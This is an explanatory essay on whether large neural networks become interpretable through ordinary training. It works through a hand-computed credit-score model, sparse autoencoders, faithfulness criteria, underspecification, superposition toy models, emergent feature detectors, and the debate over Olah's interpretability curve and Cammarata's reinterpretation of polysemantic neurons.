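# Do large AI models become interpretable without being designed for it?

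## What counts as an explanation that arises by default

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs. Explainability, a related idea, is the degree to which a system gives a person a usable and accurate account of why it produced a particular output. Today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents run on neural networks, which developers usually train to perform well, without requiring that anyone understand the result. Interpretability arises "by default" when it results from this ordinary training, in which nobody shaped the data, the architecture or the objective to aid understanding. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, and about whether it becomes less likely as models grow.

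### What a network computes, and what its builders know

A neural network is a long calculation on a list of numbers, which can represent a text, a picture or a loan application. Its basic units are called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule passes the total on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" steps let the model draw on the parts of the input most relevant at each point.

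The weights, together with some added constants, are the model's parameters. A general-purpose model has billions or trillions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. Nobody chooses their values by hand. Training starts from more or less random values and lowers a number called the loss. For a typical language model, which predicts a text one piece at a time, the loss on a text of N pieces is

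loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(each piece, given the pieces before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The training algorithm works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss falls a little, nudges them all, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. No term in the formula depends on whether a person can follow the calculation.

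So the builders of a model can know everything about how they made it and very little about how it works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the work to growing a plant in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the rest emerges. Developers can print out every weight, but they get only a very long list of numbers. Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". That remark is about what people know, so it leaves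 open whether the models have an internal order that nobody has yet worked out.

### A credit score with and without a hidden layer

Credit scoring offers a case small enough to do by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American scoring company FICO builds its credit models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Its factors include the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. Here is an invented and much simplified score that uses those three, with age in years and debt in tens of percentage points:

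score = 600 + 10 × age − 20 × debt − 40 × late payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 500 or more. Ana's accounts are five years old on average, her debt ratio is 50 per cent and she has paid late twice. She scores 600 + 50 − 100 − 80 = 470, so the lender turns her down. The lender can use the weights to tell her why. Each late payment takes 40 points off any applicant's score, so with one fewer Ana would have scored 510 and been accepted.

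Now put a hidden layer of two neurons between the factors and the score. Each neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative.

neuron 1 = 3 × late payments + debt − age

neuron 2 = age + late payments − debt

score = 600 − 25 × neuron 1 + 10 × neuron 2

For Ana, neuron 1 comes to 6 and neuron 2 to 2, so her score is 600 − 150 + 20, which is 470 again. This time, a late payment raises neuron 1, which pulls her score down, and neuron 2, which pushes it up. The net effect is to lower her score by 65 points. Ben also has two late payments, but his accounts are twelve years old and his debt ratio is 20 per cent. His neuron 1 is at zero and would stay there with one late payment fewer, so each late payment affects only neuron 2 and adds ten points to his score.

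| | Linear score | With one late payment fewer | Hidden-layer score | With one late payment fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 470 | 510 | 470 | 535 |
| Ben | 600 | 640 | 720 | 710 |

You can't answer Ana's question from any single weight in the second model, because the effect of a late payment depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on everything else in the application. With two neurons, a patient loan officer could still work out the effect on paper. With thirty neurons and the same three factors, the model can split applicants into as many as 4,526 groups, each with its own effect for a late payment.

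As Lipton argues, we shouldn't conclude that linear models are readable and networks are not. A linear model with thousands of factors is too big for anyone to hold in mind, and its weights can be fragile. For instance, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

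Lipton's larger complaint was that researchers called models interpretable without saying which of several different properties they meant. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example whether it always arrives at the same solution. Post-hoc explanations are separate from these three properties, and they give a person useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability must start with a definition.

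Three meanings of "interpretable" matter for the dispute about large models, and two of them are close to Lipton's. The first is that a person can say what a single unit, such as a neuron, responds to. The second is that a person can follow the whole computation from input to output. Nobody can work through the arithmetic of a large model, so in practice this means having a shorter description that keeps the real steps. The third is that the operator gets a true and usable account of one decision. The operator is the person who runs the system or acts on its outputs, such as a loan officer or a clinician.

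Even if a model's units are readable, people may not be able to follow its computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that if researchers divide a model into the wrong parts, even a perfect description of every part will not explain what the model does.

A complete description of the computation also doesn't guarantee a usable explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that merely handing over the algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible enough explanation, but that telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might well be.

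An operator can have that sort of account without looking inside the model. A loan officer who runs the hidden-layer score twice, once with Ana's real record and once with one late payment removed, can truthfully tell her that the second version scores 535, and that may be all she needs. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman similarly says of credit scores that a developer may want dashboards and hypothetical scenarios, while a user may only want to know which factor lowered their score.

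Evidence for one of these meanings is therefore not evidence for the others. A finding that neurons are readable is weak evidence that a clinician can use the system's explanations, and a model that gives helpful explanations may have internals nobody can understand.

### Reading units when neurons are muddled

Researchers first looked for readable units in single neurons, and found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one neuron or in a pattern across many. A popular hypothesis, superposition, is that these patterns overlap, which lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

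The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for pulling such patterns apart. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it works in two steps. An encoder turns the activations of a layer, say 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list, say 100,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original 4,000 numbers from the few entries that are active. Each entry has its own fixed pattern across the neurons, and the decoder adds these patterns together in proportion to how active the entries are. In the simplest version, training lowers

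(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the entries' activations)

where λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. The hope is that each entry will then stand for one feature. Researchers check by looking at which texts switch an entry on, and by turning it up or down. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model. When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

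A sparse autoencoder doesn't change the model it reads, so the structure it finds can count as having arisen by default, provided the structure belongs to the model and not to the tool. Work cited by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives reason to doubt this, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. Autoencoders also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million entries. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the autoencoder had missed information that GPT-4 was using.

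### How to tell whether an explanation is true

People are good at producing explanations that are plausible but false. Lipton gives the example of officials who attributed admissions decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality", explanations that often hid discrimination. He warns that a system tuned to satisfy its audience could also produce plausible but false explanations.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. The way to test it is to intervene: use the explanation to predict what some change will do, make the change, and compare. Madsen and colleagues turn this into two conditions. *Agreement* requires that

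|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance that the tester sets in advance. *Validity* requires that the change leaves the model in a condition its training covered.

The credit example illustrates both. Suppose the lender switches to the hidden-layer model but keeps telling people that a late payment costs 40 points. That explanation predicts that removing one late payment would raise Ana's and Ben's scores by 40 points each, but Ana's rises by 65 and Ben's falls by ten. The explanation is now wrong, though it sounds as sensible as it did before. "Each late payment cost you 65 points" predicts the change in Ana's score correctly, whether the tester removes one late payment or both. Validity would fail if the tester set the age of her accounts to zero and the training data contained no such applicants, because the model would be extrapolating and its score would show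 little about the role that age normally plays.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that describes an internal state in words and checks the description by trying to rebuild the state from it. For example, a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" might be explained as the model deciding to soften bad news. If someone replaced that purpose with a false one, such as guessing the reader's social class, the rebuilding score would change only as much as the new wording happened to affect the reconstruction. Altering the state and observing what the model does would distinguish the true explanation from the false one.

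Not everyone uses "faithful" to mean passing this test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently, because they differ in which comparisons they make, how they score the model's response and how they combine the scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a criterion that needs no access to the model's internals. It counts an explanation as faithful if reading it makes people better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. This standard is sensible for an operator but weaker than it may look. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. "65 points each" is behaviourally faithful for Ana, but it doesn't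 mention neurons, and anyone who applied it to Ben would get even the direction wrong.

Most explanations of large models are post-hoc, meaning that researchers compute them from a finished model that nobody trained to support them. An inherently interpretable model is one whose form or training guarantees certain explanations. The linear credit score is an example, because the weights used to calculate the score also explain it. Madsen and colleagues build a language model on this principle by passing its predictions through a layer of named concepts. They say the guarantee covers specified questions and does not make every neuron understandable. A post-hoc explanation may be just as true as a guaranteed one, but researchers have to test each one before trusting it. Lipton notes that post-hoc explanations are attractive because they don't reduce the model's predictive power.

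### The claim in dispute

An explanation arises by default only if nobody designed the model to provide it. Designed interpretability serves as the comparison for a claim that researchers dispute, that greater scale and complexity make explanations less likely to arise by default. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. Complexity refers more loosely to how many parts interact to produce an output.

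The claim is about how interpretability changes with model size, so testing it requires comparing smaller models with larger ones. Showing that today's large models are hard to understand is not enough. A large model that is readable by design is not a counterexample, because the claim's last clause excludes such models. "Explanations" can also mean any of three things, and the claim may be true for one and false for another. For example, a bigger network might well have cleaner neurons but a computation too long for anyone to follow.

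Madsen and colleagues argue that large models are opaque unless they are designed to be readable. In their view, training for prediction alone does not push a model to be readable, whereas readability that developers build into training improves with scale. A second view is that readable structure forms without being designed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they find that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A third view is that models explain themselves in writing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports this with evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers help observers predict what it will do next.

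## The case that large models are opaque unless designed otherwise

Madsen and colleagues belong to Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, so they have a stake in the claim that other large models are opaque. But other researchers have also found reasons for pessimism: many different models can fit the same data, networks pack features together, and a person can take in only so much explanation.

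### Training rewards prediction and nothing else

The loss measures only prediction, so training doesn't reward internal variables that match human concepts or ensure that "what if this word were absent?" has a definite answer. Post-hoc methods try to recover such structure from the finished model, on the assumption that it exists. Madsen and colleagues think these methods fall short because training never created the structure, and they go through the main ones in turn.

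A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Researchers nevertheless often conclude from a good result that the model represents the property. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes detected properties that played no part in the model's output, and others in which probes did well even on randomised word representations.

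Gradients have a different weakness. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. Ben, from the hidden-layer credit model, has two late payments and a score of 720. The gradient for late payments is +10, which implies that three more would raise his score to 750. His score would actually fall to 625, because the extra late payments activate neuron 1, which subtracts 25 points for each unit of activation. The gradient is correct for tiny changes, but people usually want to know about large ones, such as deleting a word or clearing a debt. Gradients predict the effects of large changes well only if the model is close to linear over the whole range. Ordinary training doesn't encourage near-linearity, and a user may have no way to check for it.

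Perturbation methods make the large change directly, by removing part of the input and recording how the output changes. SHAP, one of the best known, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. But something has to replace the removed part, and for text this is commonly a row of zeros, a random word or an arbitrary marker. A model that wasn't trained on such replacements has to extrapolate, so its output may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the role of the missing word. In Madsen and colleagues' terms for faithfulness, probes and gradients fail on agreement, because they don't predict what an intervention will do, while perturbation methods fail on validity.

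However, the trouble with absent words comes from one particular way of training. Some language models, called masked diffusion models, learn to reconstruct text in which random pieces have been replaced with a blank marker. Because blanks appear throughout such a model's training, researchers can blank out a given word and get a meaningful result. Madsen and colleagues chose this kind of training partly for that reason, but a developer who chose it only for performance would get the same benefit.

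The argument also has a gap, because a loss that doesn't reward readability doesn't penalize it either, and a readable arrangement may happen to help prediction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect some order. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so if a feature always appears as the same pattern across the neurons, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. And the rule that turns negative totals into zero acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with single neurons. Both pressures come from prediction alone. Amodei writes that models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans", yet he also recounts how researchers found, in a vision model, a car detector that works by checking for wheels underneath.

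Developers' indifference to readability means that readable structure isn't guaranteed, but it is a poor reason to deny that such structure exists. Madsen and colleagues grant that each post-hoc method can in principle succeed. Their argument also doesn't depend on size, since developers train a network of ten neurons with the same indifference as one with a trillion parameters.

### Equally accurate models with contradictory reasons

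Even if readable structure forms, chance may decide which structure it is. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. They varied details that leave this accuracy unchanged, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and then ran tests designed to expose differences between the resulting models. Equally accurate models behaved differently in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

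D'Amour and colleagues tested behaviour and not explanations, but the credit example shows how explanations can come apart too. Suppose that every applicant in the lender's records happens to fit a pattern: their debt, in tens of percentage points, is twice their number of late payments plus one. Ana fits it, with a debt of 5 and two late payments. Now compare two formulas:

score = 580 + 10 × age − 80 × late payments

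score = 620 + 10 × age − 40 × debt

Both formulas give every applicant in the records the same score as the original linear formula, and both give Ana 470. But a lender using one would tell her that her late payments lowered her score and her debt was irrelevant, while a lender using the other would tell her the reverse. Ben, whose debt is only 2, doesn't fit the pattern, and he scores 540 on one formula and 660 on the other.

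Something similar happens with real data. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) studied SHAP-type explanations on three risk-assessment datasets and found that models with nearly equal accuracy could give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations of the same case. A lender cannot detect the problem by checking whether the models' predictions differ, because the predictions can be identical, as Ana's two scores are.

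More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts the point in general form. Let o stand for everything anyone has observed and z for something hidden, such as the real reason behind an outcome. A proposed account of the hidden part is a rule q(z | o), which gives the probability of each z for a given o. Combined with the observations, it yields

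p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing this over all values of z gives back p(o), whatever q was. Every account therefore fits the observations equally well, and accuracy can't show which is true. A preference built into training, such as a penalty on large weights, may pick out one account, but not necessarily the right one. For large models, a bigger training set alone won't show which account is true.

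This implies less opacity than it might seem. Each explanation Ana receives is true of the formula that scored her, and the explanations conflict because they describe two different formulas. Researchers studying a finished model can also examine its weights and activations, as well as its inputs and outputs, and can alter them to see what happens. Underspecification does more harm to people who want to learn about the world from a model, for example whether debt really leads to default. It also harms an applicant who needs a reason that will still hold after the lender retrains the model.

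Some of the difference between two models' SHAP explanations may be measurement noise rather than a difference between the models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same SHAP estimator repeatedly on the same model, input and prediction, and the explanations still differed substantially.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that combining several models into one makes explanations more consistent, but the combined model is larger than any of its members and no easier to follow. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one with other virtues, such as using only features that people can control. A developer could also choose a readable model this way without losing accuracy, but its readability would then be the result of a deliberate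 choice.

### Packing more features than there are neurons

Superposition, in which features overlap, gives a more specific reason to expect a muddle, and one that might get worse with scale. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network small enough to understand completely. Its task is to squeeze a list of n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover the list. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

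h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features and h is the compressed version, with only m numbers. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, so Wᵀh measures how well h lines up with each feature's direction. The constants b shift the results up or down, and the maximum turns negative results into zero. Training lowers

L = the sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

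where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

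The pentagon works because of how the directions overlap. If every direction has length 1, b is zero and one feature is on at full strength, that feature correctly reads 1. Its two neighbours on the pentagon, 72 degrees away, read 0.31 although they are absent. The two features on the far side would read −0.81, but the maximum turns that into zero. The table shows this case and the case where two features are active together.

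| Features active | Read-out 1 | Read-out 2 | Read-out 3 | Read-out 4 | Read-out 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the pentagon's squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. That is much lower than the average of 0.6 for a network that gave two features perpendicular directions and ignored the rest, since it would make no error for those two and an error of 1 for each of the other three. The pentagon gives the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 occur together, because the strongest read-out is then for feature 2, which is absent. But rare features can share directions with little error because they are seldom active together. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of inputs contain two or more, compared with 81 per cent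 if each is active half the time.

For inputs with a single feature active at full strength, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − max(0, |Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum, taken over pairs of different features, measures the interference between them. Because of the maximum, directions that point away from each other add nothing to this sum, and a slightly negative b can also cut off small positive overlaps like the 0.31. In a purely linear network, an overlap of a given size causes the same interference whether it is positive or negative, and storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

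In this version of the network the two dimensions aren't really neurons, because rotating the whole arrangement would change nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions in which each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero, which makes it meaningful to ask what each unit responds to. One version had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. With separate neurons for each feature, this takes two neurons per feature, so the network had room for only 20. When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10 per cent a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 per cent all of them were highly polysemantic. The network was therefore using polysemantic neurons to compute as well as to store features.

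People expected this to get worse as models learn more, because models learn the common features of language first and the remaining features are increasingly rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who presumably turn up less than once in a million pieces of text, including some of the researchers themselves. Features that rare are ideal for packing. There is also plenty of room for them, because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's founders turned from vision models to language models, most neurons looked like "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

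*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied the amount of superposition in a toy network and found that, at a given width, networks with more superposition reached a lower loss. If that carries over to real models, training a model to predict well also pushes it towards neurons that are harder to interpret individually.

Interference matters most to someone who wants to understand a model as a whole. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suspect that it is a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the model in general (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*). In the pentagon, a researcher looking at a single input can see that feature 1 is active and discount the 0.31 at feature 2. Someone reading only the weights finds a link between the two features and has to work out whether it does anything useful or is just a side effect of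 packing.

A bigger model, however, has more dimensions in which to represent things. Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, by comparing the directions each model uses for the pieces of text it can output. A model may have more than fifty thousand of these directions and at most a few thousand dimensions to put them in, so some overlap is unavoidable. All four families showed strong superposition, but the average squared overlap roughly halved each time the number of dimensions doubled.

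This is evidence that size can reduce interference, but it covers a favourable case, because a model's vocabulary is a fixed list, while the number of concepts it represents can grow. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, with 400 equally important features and far fewer dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the extra space filled up. The effect of size on a real model therefore depends on whether it runs out of useful features before it runs out of space. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, stay constant or increase. Liu and colleagues add that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which doesn't add dimensions to the space. Even when features overlap only slightly, they don't each get their own neuron, though they are easier to separate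 with the right tool.

Changing a model's architecture might improve interpretability more than increasing its size does. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, so most neurons are idle at any moment. Elhage and colleagues expected these models to show less superposition, because superposition helps by using neurons that would otherwise be idle, and this design already saves the computation of running them. Developers adopt it for that saving, so any gain in interpretability would be a side effect.

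Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to carry over to real networks, and were much less sure about the pentagons. Their toy network shows that superposition can be the best solution to an ordinary training problem, but not how much of it a given language model has. Some now argue that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of what researchers saw in single neurons.

### Short explanations of large models

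The most direct argument about size depends on how much information people can absorb, and has little to do with how networks store features. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) draws on studies that have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. A useful explanation therefore has a maximum length, but models can keep growing, so explanations have to compress more and more. This compression loses information, since only a complete list of parameters and activations would capture everything behind a prediction. Sarkar concludes that explanations of larger models must leave out more and drift further from the computation they describe. A picture can hold more information than a paragraph, but it also has a limit.

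Training data raises the same difficulty. Someone explaining why a model has a certain habit might want to point to the texts it learned the habit from. Sarkar estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish them.

As arithmetic this is hard to fault. A 200-word explanation of a model with a trillion parameters is a thousand times more compressed than one of a model with a billion. But the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of how complicated its computation is on one input. Neuron 1 of the credit model is switched off for Ben, so his score is simply

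score = 600 + 10 × (age + late payments − debt)

This explanation leaves out half the hidden layer but still fully accounts for how the model reached Ben's score. If the lender added a thousand neurons that all stayed at zero for Ben, the model would be hundreds of times larger, but the explanation would be just as short and complete. Sarkar mentions a related idea, the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Some of a large model's size may therefore matter for finding a good solution but not for running it.

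An explanation can also leave out most of the detail and still be correct. Sarkar points out that engineers can describe the flow of a liquid with equations that ignore its molecules, and that individual parameters may likewise be the wrong level at which to describe a model. People explain their own behavior this way too. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain, but she tells her manager what he needs to know. Sarkar doubts that this will work for every decision of a very large model, because human explanations depend on shared context and often serve the speaker's interests. He thinks models are probably growing more complex faster than methods for explaining them are improving. He finds this less worrying than it sounds, since many uses of AI are low-stakes and people can benefit from a model that nobody can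 explain.

The compression argument is therefore weaker against explanations of single decisions than against explanations of whole models. An explanation of one decision has to cover only the parts of the model that affected it, and researchers can measure how much of the model that is by switching parts off. Ben's formula is enough to explain the decisions about Ben and applicants like him. But an auditor who has to say how the model will treat every applicant can't leave out neuron 1, because it caused Ana's rejection.

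## The case that readable internal structure forms during ordinary training

The arguments for opacity don't rule out readable structure that forms without being designed. Researchers have reported such structure since at least 2014, and theories about why it forms came later. Nick Cammarata proposed the boldest in October 2026. He argued that networks had been readable all along, although he had earlier helped persuade the field that they were tangled.

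### Detectors nobody asked for

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained convolutional networks to sort photographs by type of scene. These networks apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture. The labels named only the place, such as a bedroom, but the researchers found units inside the trained network that detected particular objects. Scenes consist of objects, so detecting beds helps a network tell bedrooms from kitchens. The same network could also locate objects in the picture in a single pass, without having been taught what an object was.

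Anyone who looks for detectors by eye may see what they hope to see. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues therefore published a way of counting them, called Network Dissection. They gathered pictures on which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each unit, they marked the areas of the pictures where it was most active and compared those areas with the outlines for every concept:

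overlap = (area inside both) / (area inside either)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. That standard is lenient, because a unit that marks an area as large as the concept's outlined area passes when just 8 per cent of what it marks falls inside the outlines.

Bau and colleagues also replaced each unit in a layer with a blend of all the units, in a way that kept all the layer's information. The blended layer had far fewer detectors, though a classifier could use it just as well. Useful information therefore doesn't have to come in readable units, and ordinary training had aligned some of the network's features with single units. Elhage and colleagues later argued that a rule acting on each neuron separately favors this alignment, which would explain the result.

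In language, the best-known early example is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character, and found that one of its 4,096 memory units tracked whether the review was favorable. The training data had no labels marking reviews as good or bad. When the researchers held the unit at 1 while the network generated text, it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints about a blank package and "a waste of time and money". This showed that the unit affected what the network wrote, which a probe alone could not have shown.

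So readable units can form without being designed for, in both image and text models. But researchers wrote up the sentiment neuron because it was readable, and the other 4,095 units could all be unreadable. None of these findings shows what happens as models grow.

### A curve with two peaks

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) reported a guess by Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, about how readability changes as models get stronger. In his view, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", because they are too weak to express the right concepts and rely on mixtures of bad rules of thumb. Readability peaks again near human ability, as the model's abstractions become crisp and resemble the ones people use. It declines beyond that point because the abstractions become increasingly alien.

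Models on the far slope are hard to read because their concepts are better than ours, unlike models in the valley, which are hard to read because their concepts are poor. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, someone asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any human. He said he could only speculate, but hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort. He expected the far slope to consist of ideas that are very useful to anyone who can absorb them but "take more and more effort to understand". If he is right, people could still learn to read very strong models.

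Olah later said that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He listed the observations he had in mind in the same comment, which he left under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a forum post that questioned the curve.

| Model | Olah's impression |
|---|---|
| Classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer | Easy to understand |
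| The same with one hidden layer | Very hard |
| Large convolutional classifiers of digits or tiny photographs | Perhaps slightly easier |
| AlexNet, an early network for ordinary photographs | Noticeably more readable, with quite a few clear neurons |
| InceptionV1, a stronger photograph classifier from 2014 | More readable still |

Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and he offered several explanations besides the original one. The weaker models may have overfitted, meaning that they learned accidents of their training examples. The photograph models had a harder dataset, which leaves less room for overfitting. The later models may also have had less superposition, since a network with more neurons sometimes packs fewer features together. These two effects could interact, because overfitted features respond to a few very specific cases, and rare features are the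 easiest to pack together. It's also possible that the pattern is peculiar to vision, or to the models he happened to study. Olah suspected a mixture of these explanations, but he thought superposition was the main cause in language models, because their features tend to be rarer.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, objected that language models don't follow the curve. He said single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images", where tiny models are very hard to read. The post's author answered that tiny transformers might be on the first peak and today's large models still in the valley. That would reconcile Nanda's observation with the curve, but the curve predicts little unless someone specifies in advance where models belong on it, because a line that falls, rises and falls again can fit almost any pair of models.

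One commenter proposed plotting the amount of a model's ability that people can explain on the vertical axis, instead of the share. Researchers might understand nine of the ten things a tiny model can do, and a thousand of the ten thousand things a large one can do. The share would fall from 90 per cent to 10, but the amount would grow more than a hundredfold. An auditor who has to vouch for the whole model cares about the share, but a scientist who hopes to learn from it may care more about the amount.

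Daniel Filan, in a later review of Hubinger's post, doubted the evidence for the rising stretch. Stronger image classifiers do appear to use more human concepts, but Filan pointed out that nobody could be confident of this without knowing how the network constructs those concepts. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. He added that a simple concept may still be hard to find. People easily grasp each other's everyday concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

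### Looking again at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata discusses those bizarre pictures and argues that researchers blamed networks for faults that lay partly in their tools. He presents the essay as informal research and a "working hypothesis". He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a commercial interest in networks being readable, just as Guide Labs has one in ordinary networks being opaque. But he is retracting conclusions he helped publish, and he says he had been pessimistic.

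A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons with feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. Gao Yunyi (2026), who described the essay in *Overturning Everything!* for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains that these images could be misleading. InceptionV1's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the artificial images even when they had little to do with the neuron's function.

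Cammarata's team changed the analysis by keeping the procedure close to the activation patterns that real photographs produce, and by examining what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it predicts that the neuron will respond to a fireboat, which nobody would expect from a cat-and-car detector. But a description of what activates a neuron doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the signal, and that use is central to the second classic case.

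In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They published it in *Zoom In* (2020) as an example of superposition, in which the network had run short of space and stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons. If so, some later neuron should respond to that combination and recover the car feature. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination".

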